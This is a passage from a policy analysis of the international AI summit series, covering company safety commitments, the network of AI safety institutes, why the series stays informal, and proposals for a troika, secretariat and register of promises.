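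France could have left these plans off its agenda, but the companies had named its summit as their deadline. Letting them present their work there would produce easy good news, while France would have to explain a refusal. Future hosts are bound only in the weak sense that they face similar incentives.

Two circumstances helped. Everyone already knew that France would be the host, because Britain had announced it at Bletchley Park. The British safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, also checked on the companies before the deadline. In November 2024 they held a conference, part of a "Road to France" programme, where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks, according to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues. Britain was therefore still doing some of the follow-up that a secretariat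 would typically do, a year after its own summit.

The deadline seems to have worked. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit opened, Amazon published one around the time it opened, and Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

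A cluster of publications around the due date is good evidence that the date mattered, though less so for companies that would have published anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so for them the pledge mostly confirmed existing policy. A company can also meet the deadline with a vague framework, or later ignore the one it published.

The commitments set only one deadline, however, and nothing was due after Paris. Dennis and colleagues anticipated this before the summit and urged governments to make the summit series the main forum for tracking the frameworks, with regular updates from the companies and more signatories from China, where only Zhipu AI had signed. The Paris statement noted earlier voluntary commitments but set no date for another round.

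### What New Delhi did with the idea

India used the same device for a different subject. Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The companies made two promises:

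- to publish statistics about how people use their AI systems, so that governments can better judge the effects on jobs and the economy;
- to improve the testing of their systems in different languages and cultures, especially those that developers have neglected.

The statistics must be anonymous and are due "by the next AI Summit", according to ThePrint. The Geneva summit is therefore the deadline, as the Paris summit was for the Seoul pledge.

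The New Delhi commitments add nothing on safety frameworks. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that they made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. Nolan discussed them under the heading of safety commitments, though neither promise deals with the catastrophic risks that the Seoul frameworks were meant to address. They may still be useful, because a model that behaves well in English can behave worse in a language its developer has barely tested.

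The new pledge is also a weaker test of the mechanism. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published research on how people use their models, so at least two signatories can probably meet the first promise by continuing what they do. The second seems to have no deadline. Companies also have sixteen months this time instead of nine, because the deadline is tied to the Geneva summit. If Switzerland postponed the summit, the statistics would be due later too, and if the series ended, they might never be due.

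The Indian version is an improvement in one respect. Companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit. The OECD runs that framework, where companies publish their answers. Anyone could then check on a company without waiting for Switzerland to put the matter on its programme.

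Groups outside government also set themselves summit deadlines. After Paris, Partnership on AI began a year-long project on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are safe and work as claimed. It released the results in New Delhi and has made two further commitments for Geneva. Like the safety report, this work continued under a new host without instruction from the previous one.

### Technical work: the network of safety institutes

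An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first ones around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and governments at the Seoul summit announced plans to connect them in an international network. Dennis and colleagues list ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

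The network can survive a change of summit host quite easily because each government pays for its own institute and the members arrange their own meetings and research. They have also run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same AI system and compare methods and results. Members can present this work at a summit, but they don't need one to do it.

The institutes do depend on domestic politics. Shortly after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues think the new names reflect a change of purpose, with the institutes now seeking voluntary commitments from companies, helping to set technical standards and testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Earlier worries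 about bias and freedom of speech have become less central.

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name is clumsy but accurate, since members are trying to agree on how to measure what advanced models can do, so that test results from one country are meaningful in another. Dropping "safety" may have made it easier for the United States to stay, because its administration dislikes the term.

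Most summit participants are outside the network. China and India were not founding members, and Velasco and colleagues warned that China and others might feel excluded if the summits relied too heavily on the network. At New Delhi, fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a separate Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to The Asia Group. The new network may fill part of the gap, but as research institutions, its members lack the official access to new models that some government institutes have negotiated with AI companies.

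### Which deliverables have money behind them?

Who pays for a summit initiative is a better guide to whether it will last than how warmly governments welcomed it in a declaration.

| Has its own budget | Relies mainly on one government | Nobody picked it up |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI; ROOST | The International AI Safety Report; the Global AI Impact Commons | The Seoul governments' shared risk thresholds |

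The network of institutes falls between the first two columns because several governments each pay for a part of it. If one government left, the rest could continue, though losing the American or British institute would weaken the network much more than losing most others.

Current AI is the best-funded body to come out of a summit. It is a foundation for public interest AI, meaning systems and data that serve the public and might not be provided by the market. The French government, private foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce backed its launch in Paris, with initial commitments of $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Martin Tisné, who had led the summit's work on public interest AI, founded it. ROOST, which develops free tools for online safety, started at the same summit with about $27 million from technology companies and foundations.

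Both organisations could continue without a place on a later host's agenda, even if there were never another summit. For the same reason, they do little for the series. Current AI has its own donors and purpose, and the governments that meet in Geneva will have no authority to give it work. A foundation like this carries one summit's ideas forward but doesn't help the next host deal with unfinished business.

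**The Global AI Impact Commons**, launched at New Delhi, is less certain to last. It is an online collection of AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits, described in a standard format so that governments can compare them. Each entry covers the project's results and partners, and the money, technology and staff another country would need to replicate it. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for courtrooms in India. Its makers are also testing it in African countries, where a shared common law history makes it easier to adapt.

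Singh and colleagues support the idea but warn that somebody must keep checking and updating the entries, and that the Commons will need a permanent institutional framework and stable funding. Without them, it could become an unreliable archive. This decline would be hard to spot from outside, because a neglected website can stay online for years. People would notice if Britain stopped supporting the safety report, because no new edition would appear before a summit.

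India's working group on safe and trusted AI had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI systems. At the summit, India announced the Trusted AI Commons, which appears to be the same project with "safety" dropped from the name. In a later joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders of India and Japan encouraged "relevant institutions" to explore working together through it. This is some evidence that the project is continuing, though the passage doesn't specify who would pay for it or do the work.

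Some of the New Delhi summit's other products need much less upkeep. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists a playbook on workforce development and another on making AI infrastructure resilient. A playbook can stay useful for a few years without any staff, until its advice goes out of date.

At the Seoul summit, governments planned to set shared thresholds for when a model's risks become severe. The work had no lead government and no budget, and the later declarations did not mention the thresholds.

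The companies at Seoul also had to include thresholds in their frameworks, and each wrote its own. Most thresholds in use today are therefore ones that companies set for themselves, with different definitions of what counts as too dangerous.

The two Seoul promises covered much the same subject and had the same deadline, but one named 16 companies, any of which could fail in public, while the other gave 27 governments and the EU a joint task, so no single one would be blamed if it wasn't done. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though the governments also had the harder job. A company can write a threshold by itself, whereas the governments had to agree on one, and a new American administration with other priorities took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

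### What does one host hand to the next?

The summits have no standard handover procedure. No host has published a list of open commitments for its successor, and outgoing and incoming hosts have no agreed period in which they share the work.

The closest thing to a proper handover was at Seoul, which British officials co-organised, so they could pass on contacts and unfinished business as they worked. Later hosts also had some contact with their predecessors, but apart from the announcement of the next host, there is little public evidence of what officials passed on.

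The summits have a mixed record of taking up the previous one's work. A draft statement leaked before the Paris summit made "only the most cursory allusion to the Bletchley aims", according to RUSI. Velasco had suggested joint working groups that would continue from one summit to the next and could be added, merged or removed. India instead set up seven groups of its own.

Singh and colleagues expect India's emphasis on developing countries to "be difficult to walk back" in Geneva. The Swiss have at least promised "prosperity and progress for all", so the theme has survived so far. But safety could have seemed just as hard to reverse after Bletchley Park, and the Paris summit gave it only part of one workstream. The same essays suggest that Switzerland could start talks on a CERN-like institution to audit AI models for the world, though the New Delhi Declaration doesn't require the Swiss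 to consider it.

Individuals seem to hold much of the knowledge that carries over between summits. Organisers of earlier summits attended the workshop behind the 2025 Oxford memo, where they could compare notes after their official jobs had ended. Bengio co-wrote both the memo and its July 2026 update with Benjamin Prud'homme, who works in the safety report's secretariat at Mila. Prud'homme's colleague Jonathan Barry joined them for the update. All three are well placed to know what gets lost between summits, though their work would also benefit from the more durable secretariat they recommend. Swiss officials can ask people like these what earlier hosts promised, provided they know who they are.

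## What kind of international organization is the series, and why did states choose an informal one?

The AI summits fall between a conference series and an informal intergovernmental organisation, and at present they look more like a conference series. Political scientists use "informal intergovernmental organisation" for groups such as the G7 and G20, whose states meet regularly for a shared purpose without a founding treaty or an independent secretariat. The AI summits also have no treaty or secretariat, but it is hard to say who their members are.

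### What counts as an informal organisation?

The usual definition comes from Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, who thought scholars had concentrated too much on treaty-based bodies. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, later listed 149 informal organisations created since 1815. To get onto the list, a body had to pass three tests:

- It brings together three or more states, and sends people senior enough to make political commitments, such as ministers.
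- The states explicitly share expectations about an ongoing purpose, but have no treaty.
- They meet repeatedly, without a permanent secretariat or headquarters.

A body can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree. An early draft of the 2013 article, Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, arranged the possibilities from loose to formal. These are some of them:

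| Arrangement | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | Governments reach an understanding at a meeting | Louvre Accord on exchange rates |
| Formal consultations | Parties meet a few times to work towards a formal agreement | Six-party talks on North Korea |
| Conference series | Governments come as guests; the organisers borrow a secretariat | Earth Summit |
| Informal intergovernmental organisation | States are members and keep meeting, with no independent secretariat | G8 (now the G7), G20 |
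| Formal intergovernmental organisation | A treaty, members and an independent secretariat | World Trade Organization, NATO |
| Autonomous organisation | A treaty body that can make and enforce rules centrally | European Union |

The draft puts the G8 at the most organised end of the informal category, because its summits followed well-rehearsed routines and its sherpas kept to strict customs, though Vabulas and Snidal warn that the order is only approximate. Their other example of a conference series is the Copenhagen climate conference, which was a session of a treaty body with its own secretariat.

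Most new international organisations are now informal. Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance* reports that the number of informal organisations has risen from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has risen from 320 to 340. Britain's decision to start the summit series without a treaty in 2023 was therefore fairly ordinary.

### Do the AI summits pass the tests?

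The summits pass the test on meetings because it requires only that states expect to meet again, so the growing gaps between summits don't disqualify them. There have been four summits since 2023, and Velasco and colleagues, in their July 2026 update, treat the hosts as announced through 2028. The summits rely on the host's staff, which is normal for an informal organisation such as the G20.

Attendance is senior enough too. The 2020 list leaves out partnerships between governments and business, such as the World Economic Forum. Companies sign pledges of their own at the AI summits, but states are the main participants because governments host the summits and negotiate the declarations. The list also leaves out single-country foreign policy projects, such as China's Belt and Road Forum. Bletchley Park alone might have looked like a British project, but the series looks much less like one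 now that France and India have run summits with different priorities.

The series has more difficulty meeting the test of shared purpose. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes the change from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as part of a wider move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, though it adds that each change had its own cause. After two summits, Velasco was still arguing that the series needed a clearly defined niche, which suggests that the participants had not agreed on one.

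However, a body can change its subject and still qualify. The G7, G20 and BRICS all grew from handling crises to governing many issues, according to *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*. When an organisation changes its name, Vabulas and Snidal still count it as the same one if it covers the same general issues and keeps some of its members. The AI summits would meet that test. Their participants seem to share the broad purpose of discussing AI at a high level, but no longer a narrow one. The loss of a narrow purpose matters more for the summits than for the G7, whose seven members would still be a recognisable group if they changed the subject entirely.

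The series fits the definition of an informal organization least well on membership. In 2013 Vabulas and Snidal excluded conference series from that definition because the people attending "are not members of an organization but rather are invited guests to a discussion", which describes the AI summits well. A G7 country that rejects a communiqué is still a member the following year, whereas the United States and Britain, after rejecting the Paris statement, were welcome in New Delhi only because India wanted them there.

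By 2020 Vabulas and Snidal had loosened this test. States now count as members if they attend, share in the activities and are generally expected to take part, and the list of members can change from one meeting to the next. The only conference series they still exclude are those with a specific, time-limited job, such as the 19th-century conferences on the international monetary system. The AI summits have no end date. Under the 2020 rules, the governments that have attended from Bletchley Park onward could reasonably count as members, and perhaps many of those that joined later could too.

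The stricter test of 2013 is more useful here because it shows what makes these summits unusual. Nobody can be sure which governments belong at the Geneva summit until Switzerland has invited them. The series is also unusually large for an informal organisation. The average informal organisation has 24 members and only 4% have more than 100, whereas more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that informal organisations are worse at coordinating large groups because they have no staff to do it.

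The summits also make few collective decisions. States in informal organisations typically decide things together without creating legal duties or handing authority to an international body, according to Abbott and Biersteker's *Soft Pooling* (2024). An AI summit's declaration involves less joint decision-making, because each government chooses whether to join.

Few scholars seem to have classified the series directly. The closest attempt is the 2025 Oxford memo by Velasco and colleagues, including Duncan Snidal. They call the series an "improvised sequence of summits" and discuss the case for "a new informal group" of the most advanced AI nations, which suggests they did not think one existed yet. But the memo is a policy briefing, so this wording is weak evidence of how Snidal would classify the series in his own dataset.

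Another way to classify AI bodies is by how formal they are. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) scores them on whether they have a charter, a secretariat, a budget, decision rules and a defined membership. WAICO, the organisation China has proposed, comes last because it had only a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. The AI summits would also score low, since only the individual hosts have budgets. Yet there have been four summits, which have produced declarations and company pledges, so a low score for formality does not mean a body is inactive.

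Some developments would move the series up to the category of the G7:

- a public list of governments with a standing invitation;
- a declaration that says what the series is for and commits its endorsers to continue it;
- an agreed rule for choosing hosts.

The clearest evidence that the series is an international organization would be a government attending by right when the host would have preferred to leave it out. If a future host dropped many of the regular participants or made AI a minor topic, the summits would hardly count as a series.

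### Why informal?

Britain called a meeting and other countries offered to host the next ones. Governments never jointly decided that the series should be informal. The G7 began in a similar way. Its first summit, at Rambouillet in France in 1975, was supposed to be the only one, but it went well enough that the leaders kept meeting.

Later hosts could have proposed something more formal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the Paris summit, had called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. This was one of three proposals in the recommendations of France's national AI commission. The summit did not create such an organisation, but it did produce a large fund for public interest AI, which resembles another of the three proposals.

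Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal organizations when they want to stay flexible, protect their sovereignty, limit bureaucracy, control information, save time, or deal with uncertainty in a crisis. Some of these reasons fit the AI summits much better than others.

Speed explains well why the series began informally, because Britain could hold the first summit without waiting for governments to ratify anything. It does not explain well why the series is still informal three years later. The gap between the New Delhi and Geneva summits is sixteen months, and governments could have negotiated a basic charter in that time if they had wanted one.

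States chose an informal organization partly because it costs little, particularly for guests, who pay no membership fee and have no permanent office to fund. The host still has to find several million dollars, so informality mostly shifts the cost to one government rather than removing it. Informality also makes bargaining faster. The EU took less than three months to get from its first notice about the Paris statement to approving the text, which would be very quick for a treaty.

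**Secrecy** is the least convincing reason, because a government that wanted it would not have invited hundreds of thousands of visitors to New Delhi. Informal organisations can be very private, like the Club de Berne, where European intelligence services exchange information, and leaders at Bletchley Park could presumably talk more freely because nobody had to publish minutes. But Vabulas and Snidal also point out that informality can make a meeting more open by letting outsiders work beside officials, which fits the summits better. At Seoul, AI companies could make their own promises without anyone first settling their legal status in an international organisation.

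**Uncertainty** is a stronger reason. Governments in 2023 did not know how capable AI would become, what other governments wanted, or which rules would still make sense a few years later. A declaration is easy to abandon or replace when the technology changes, whereas a treaty might fix a definition of dangerous AI that soon becomes outdated. But governments facing an uncertain risk also need reliable information about it. The International AI Safety Report has its own secretariat, which suggests that governments will accept a permanent staff for gathering evidence before they accept one for running their meetings.

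Rivalry between great powers is probably the main reason the series has stayed informal. A charter would have to settle whether China and the United States had equal votes, whether either had a veto and where the staff would be based. Without a charter, Britain could include China in the larger meetings and leave it out of the smaller ones, and China could endorse some texts and not others.

Governments often choose informal organisations when their security is involved. In the 2020 dataset, 32% of informal organisations deal mainly with security, against 4% of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal think states are especially reluctant to give up autonomy over security. The most capable AI models have military and intelligence uses, so states may well be reluctant to give up autonomy over AI too.

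### Roger's domestic explanation

All these reasons assume that governments choose the form that best suits an international problem. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, doubts this and looks for the causes inside powerful states. Officials may prefer informal cooperation because it leaves them in charge of their dealings with foreign counterparts, and politicians may use it to get around opponents who could block a treaty. Powerful states can then get other countries to accept the form they prefer. If he is right, many informal organisations may be poorly suited to the problems they are meant to solve.

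The AI summits fit parts of this account. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but Biden could endorse the Bletchley Declaration without a Senate vote. The Trump administration could turn down the Paris statement just as easily. Sunak prepared his summit through two personal representatives, which kept it close to the prime minister's office. The network of safety institutes seems to fit the version about officials better, because the institutes' specialists deal directly with their counterparts abroad.

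None of this proves that leaders chose the format to avoid a legislature, which may only have been a convenient result. Better evidence would be British or American papers from 2023 showing that officials considered a treaty and dropped it because they expected to lose a vote at home. The account also doesn't easily explain why India and Switzerland kept the format, since neither is among the leading AI powers. Their governments may have seen no reason to give up the freedom earlier hosts had.

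### What does informality cost?

Informal organisations tend to have little institutional memory because the staff change with the host. Vabulas and Snidal note that rotating hosts often want more control over the agenda. At the AI summits, hosts also control the guest list.

Monitoring is also weak, since no summit office was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. ITU reports that a civil society group unofficially reviewed the 16 companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul and found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. This is a worse result than the flurry of publications around the Paris deadline suggests.

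Vabulas and Snidal argue that informal organisations work well when states mainly need to share information or agree on a common approach, and badly when each has a reason to cheat. Comparing test results is mostly a problem of the first kind. An agreement to delay a dangerous model would give each state a reason to cheat, because a country that secretly carried on could gain an advantage over those that stopped. The current format therefore suits an annual discussion of evidence much better than an agreement on limits.

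The third drawback is that strong states may dominate. The political scientist Randall Stone argues that formal rules give weak states more influence than their resources would, while informal ones favour the powerful. Vabulas and Snidal think this is too simple, because powerful states also write formal rules to suit themselves, and weaker states also organise informally, as developing countries do in the Group of 77.

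The summits offer evidence for both views. India, which is not one of the two leading AI powers, used its turn as host to make development the main focus. But it also produced a text that the United States could accept, and a small country that threatened to stay away would not have similar influence. Under the climate convention, a small country would at least have a seat and could object to a decision.

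Governments also differ in expertise. Johnstone (2024) argues in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that how formal a body is affects how its members exercise power and how much expertise influences their decisions. The summits have no permanent staff to brief everyone, so a government without its own AI specialists has to rely on published work such as the Safety Report, or on what richer governments and companies tell it.

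This may be one reason why poorer countries join fewer informal organisations. Each old G8 country belongs to between 47 and 59, while some small African and island states belong to only five to ten. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that African governments may prefer formal organisations because their secretariats provide technical help and attractive jobs. The AI summits have no secretariat to provide such help or jobs.

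### Can a series of meetings become an organisation?

Velasco and colleagues call this the "reverse" path to an institution, and the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe is an earlier example. During the Cold War, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, negotiated principles on borders, human rights and other matters. Their leaders signed these as the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The Act was not a treaty, and the conference had no permanent secretariat.

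However, the participants agreed in the Final Act to meet again in Belgrade in 1977. Further long meetings followed in Madrid and Vienna. In Paris in 1990, after communist governments fell across eastern Europe, the leaders set up a small secretariat and offices for preventing conflict and supporting elections. In 1994 they decided to rename the conference the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) from January 1995.

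Vabulas and Snidal count the OSCE among eleven informal organisations that gained both a treaty and a secretariat. Whether it gained a treaty is questionable, because the OSCE grew out of political commitments and states never ratified a founding charter for it. A conference can evidently acquire offices and staff without first settling its legal status.

Most informal organisations do not gain both a treaty and a secretariat. Of the 149 in the dataset, 94 were still fully informal in 2017, 21 had added only a secretariat, and four had added only a treaty. Those that gained both took more than 20 years on average, though that average is raised by the conferences that became the Organization of American States, which took 122 years. The AI summits are only three years old, so the fact that they are still informal is little evidence that they will remain so.

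The European conference had two advantages that the AI summits lack. Its participants were a known group from the start, and they had agreed in writing on when to meet next. It became an organisation only after a political upheaval had made its members' interests much more alike. Velasco and colleagues warn that starting without a formal structure saves effort at first but can complicate later negotiations as countries and issues are added. For the AI summits, those negotiations would have to start by deciding who is a member, and about 100 governments now have some reason to expect a place.

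## Would a secretariat, a steering group or a troika make the series work better?

The most detailed plan for giving the AI summits more structure depends on choosing a small group of member governments, which the series has so far avoided doing. Velasco and colleagues published it at Oxford on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit, researchers from Beijing and Shanghai, and two employees of Google DeepMind. They did not necessarily agree with every recommendation, and some parts of the plan are hard to reconcile.

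A troika of three successive hosts would probably help with dates, handovers and unfinished promises. A secretariat or a steering group could do more, but would need agreement from many more governments.

### The Oxford plan

The plan covers five elements of the summits' design.

| Element | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; turns by region; joint hosting | Bidding within the region whose turn it is, two years ahead |
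| Secretariat | The host's own staff; a small team that stays when hosts change; a fully independent office | The small team that stays |
| Participants | The host decides; fixed members; fixed members plus guests; open to all | Two tracks, one for core members and one for a wider group |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together |
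| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups in between; every six months or so; yearly, with a smaller meeting in between | Yearly, with a smaller meeting in between |

The most important part of the proposal is the two-track model. Track 1 would be a core group of governments that discuss only the governance of advanced AI, with the leading AI companies as observers. Governments would qualify through their AI capabilities, the developers in their jurisdiction, their experts or their regulation. Track 2 would be a larger meeting on how AI can serve the public, and the host would largely choose the guest list and agenda. Velasco and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

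Suppose governments planned the 2029 summit this way. In 2027, core governments from the region whose turn it was would submit bids, and the whole core group would vote. The winner would join the hosts of 2027 and 2028 in a troika, a coordinating group of the previous, current and next hosts. The three would write a shared roadmap, as successive holders of the EU Council presidency do for each 18-month period. A small permanent team would keep the records and track promises, and each host would add its own staff. Between summits, the core group would meet to review technical progress and the latest scientific evidence.

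The core group resembles the smaller meeting on the second day at Bletchley Park, except that China would be a member. Including China would make any agreement more significant but harder to reach, and would make frank discussion of security less likely.

One part of the plan has held up well. The Paris and New Delhi summits greatly expanded the equivalent of Track 2, while nothing like Track 1 survived. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues again argue for two tracks, so that public engagement does not crowd out work on the most advanced systems.

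Smaller countries have an obvious reason to dislike the model, because a few governments would discuss the most powerful technology while everyone else discussed its benefits. BOOM reports that in New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They do, but those institutions don't focus on the most capable systems, and that gap is the memo's own reason for having a Track 1.

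### Who would win an argument over the agenda?

The memo is inconsistent about who would set the agenda. In its summary table, the preferred option is for three successive hosts to plan together. The chapter on agendas instead proposes a steering committee of core members, which would maintain the roadmap and set the agenda for Track 1. The executive summary adds that hosts keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables".

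These rules could easily conflict. Suppose most core governments wanted the Geneva summit to revive the plan ministers made in Seoul for shared risk thresholds, but the three hosts preferred to discuss jobs. Under the summary table, the hosts could keep thresholds off the agenda, but under the chapter on agendas, the committee could put them on. Switzerland could then hold the session and use its authority over deliverables to make sure it produced no results.

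The most sensible reading is that the committee decides what the core group discusses, the three hosts plan the work, and the current host decides what its summit publishes. This would still improve on the present arrangement. France never had to explain why the Paris statement left out thresholds, but under this plan a host would have to allow the discussion and then justify the lack of a result to the other core members.

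The memo does not specify how the committee would make decisions. If it required consensus, the United States or China could keep any topic off the agenda. If a majority were enough, the other members could outvote them, but either country could respond by sending a junior official.

The proposed committee is also narrower than the one France set up for the Paris summit, which included people from civil society, universities and industry. Velasco and colleagues warn that such a committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental members have only a token role, and they cite the Global Partnership on AI as an example. But they would restrict their own committee to core members, so civil society would lose even its limited place.

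### Could Switzerland have hosted under this plan?

Only core members could bid to host. The memo tentatively lists sixteen: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The list includes all four hosts so far, as well as the Emirates and Japan, which both want to host a later summit, but not Switzerland, the host for 2027.

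This is awkward because Velasco and colleagues also want neutral venues, so that the major AI powers will come. Switzerland's communications and foreign ministries used much the same argument in 2025 when they urged their government to host. Their drafts, released under Switzerland's transparency law as UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), present the country as a bridge-builder in a world of growing rivalry over AI. (UVEK and EDA are the ministries' German initials.)

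The core group could admit Switzerland, since the list is provisional and the memo calls for periodic reviews. The Swiss ministries could point to the country's research, including a language model that its two federal technology institutes were training. But it would be better to let any country bid to host and leave only the vote to the core group, because a country can be a good place for rivals to meet without being a leading AI developer.

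Rotating the host by region would be harder to fix. The memo gives Africa as an example of a region that could take a turn, but none of the sixteen is in Africa or Latin America, so no African government could bid when Africa's turn came. Hosts have so far alternated between Europe and Asia without any rule, and a summit in the Emirates would continue the pattern. The Oxford rule might add North America but would still leave out Africa and Latin America.

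### How much of the plan has happened?

Velasco and colleagues set deadlines for their plan. Counting from its publication date, the first fell in early August 2025 and the second in early February 2026.

| Due | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Name the next three hosts | India only; Switzerland had volunteered. The Emirates followed in February 2026 |
| August 2025 | Start setting up a secretariat | Not done |
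| February 2026 | Formalise who takes part | Not done |
| February 2026 | Have three hosts plan together | Informal contact, but no published roadmap |
| February 2026 | Create standard handover procedures | None published |
| February 2026 | Set up regular engagement with the UN | Some contact, but no standing arrangement announced |
| After February 2026 | Review the structure and priorities | Velasco and colleagues published a review; no joint review by governments is known |

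The only clear progress is on naming hosts. If the Emirates' claim to host the 2028 summit holds, the series will have come close to the memo's standard of two years' notice, although the Emirates volunteered and did not have to win a vote.

The timetable was very ambitious, and its steps were in an odd order. Core members were supposed to choose the hosts, but governments would name three hosts in the first six months and decide on the core members only afterwards. Someone else would therefore have had to choose those three hosts. The memo does not say who would choose the first core members either, though a willing host could invite them.

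The summits have recurred, but Velasco and colleagues found in July 2026 that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. ITU had written in 2025 that the series had shifted "from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process". Velasco and colleagues argue that these arrangements limit the series' long-term influence on policy. That is plausible but hard to test, because there is no more structured version to compare it with.

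### Is there already a troika?

In a May 2025 draft, the Swiss ministries wrote that there was no formal way to choose hosts but that "eine Art Troika" (a kind of troika) had developed among the previous, current and next hosts. Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024, two months before Prime Minister Modi publicly offered to host. They later helped chair India's working groups.

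However, for most of that time nobody officially held the third place in the troika. In a draft from December 2025, UVEK and EDA wrote that India would decide who hosted in 2027 and had not yet officially approved Switzerland. They reported "certain positive signals" from India but also unnamed rival candidates, and they expected an answer only shortly before the New Delhi summit. Switzerland was therefore helping India while still seeking its approval to host the next summit.

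A late decision on the next host can suit the sitting host, because every candidate has a reason to help it until the choice is made. The Swiss set aside 130,000 francs to win the right to host the next summit, most of it for a stand, an event and travel to New Delhi. They also planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The decision may have come late only because India was busy with its own summit. But choosing hosts two years ahead would remove this source of influence, which a sitting host might not want to give up.

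The delay also limits what a troika can do. Switzerland could not commit to following up on New Delhi's results while it was unsure whether it would host. The rival candidates had even less reason to plan for a summit they might not host.

### What could India, Switzerland and the Emirates settle together?

For the Geneva summit, the troika would consist of India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. They could resolve some of the series' outstanding issues quickly but would be unable to resolve others.

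| Question | Could the three hosts settle it? |
|---|---|
| What is the Emirates' role in Geneva? | Yes |
| When will the 2028 summit take place? | Yes |
| Who will collect the statistics that AI companies promised to publish by the Geneva summit? | Yes |
| Who will maintain India's online collection of AI projects? | Yes, if one of them pays |
| Who will host in 2029? | Probably, if other governments accept their choice |
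| Which AI risks are severe enough to require limits? | No |
| Will the United States and China sign the next declaration? | No |

**The Emirates' role** should be the easiest to settle. The two governments need only agree on a short list of duties and on whether the Emirates are a co-chair. *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (Middle East AI News, 2026) reported that they are, but informal contact between the governments has not led to a public clarification, perhaps because they disagree or because neither minds the ambiguity.

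**Company promises** could benefit most from a troika. In New Delhi, for example, thirteen companies promised usage statistics. India knows what they agreed to, Switzerland can give them a session in Geneva, and the Emirates could ask for an update in 2028. The Seoul pledge had only one deadline, but three hosts acting together could set a second before the first arrived.

A troika could also make working groups last longer. France, India and Switzerland each planned their own groups, and the Swiss budget from December 2025 allowed for about five. If the three hosts kept the same members and subject for even two groups, those groups would not have to start again at each summit.

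Shared risk thresholds are much harder to agree on. None of the three countries was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and most of the leading AI developers are based elsewhere. The three countries could put thresholds on the agenda and commission a paper, but they could not make the United States or China accept a limit.

The troika's members would also have little experience of the earlier summits. None of these three governments organised the Bletchley Park or Seoul summits, and only India helped run Paris, as co-chair. France could have told India about the thresholds, and India could have told Switzerland, but the subject disappears if one host drops it. The climate talks avoid this problem because unfinished business carries over automatically.

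Troikas therefore suit practical matters on which the hosts broadly agree. They are also the smallest arrangement that would last beyond a single summit. Switzerland can adopt any procedure for Geneva, but the Emirates would have to agree to follow it in 2028.

### A public register of promises

A register is a public list of what governments and companies have promised. It needs no core group or permanent headquarters, so one host could start it alone.

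On 6 May 2026, the Swiss communications office, an Indian university centre and the Global Network Initiative held an online workshop about the Geneva summit, which more than 65 people joined. Participants wanted each promise to have a named owner and a deadline, with a review between summits and some independent monitoring. The group from Asia suggested requiring anyone who proposes a session to ensure that every promise made there has an owner and a review process.

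An entry for New Delhi's usage statistics might look like this:

- **Promise:** publish anonymous statistics on how people use the company's AI systems.
- **Owner:** each of the thirteen companies, listed separately.
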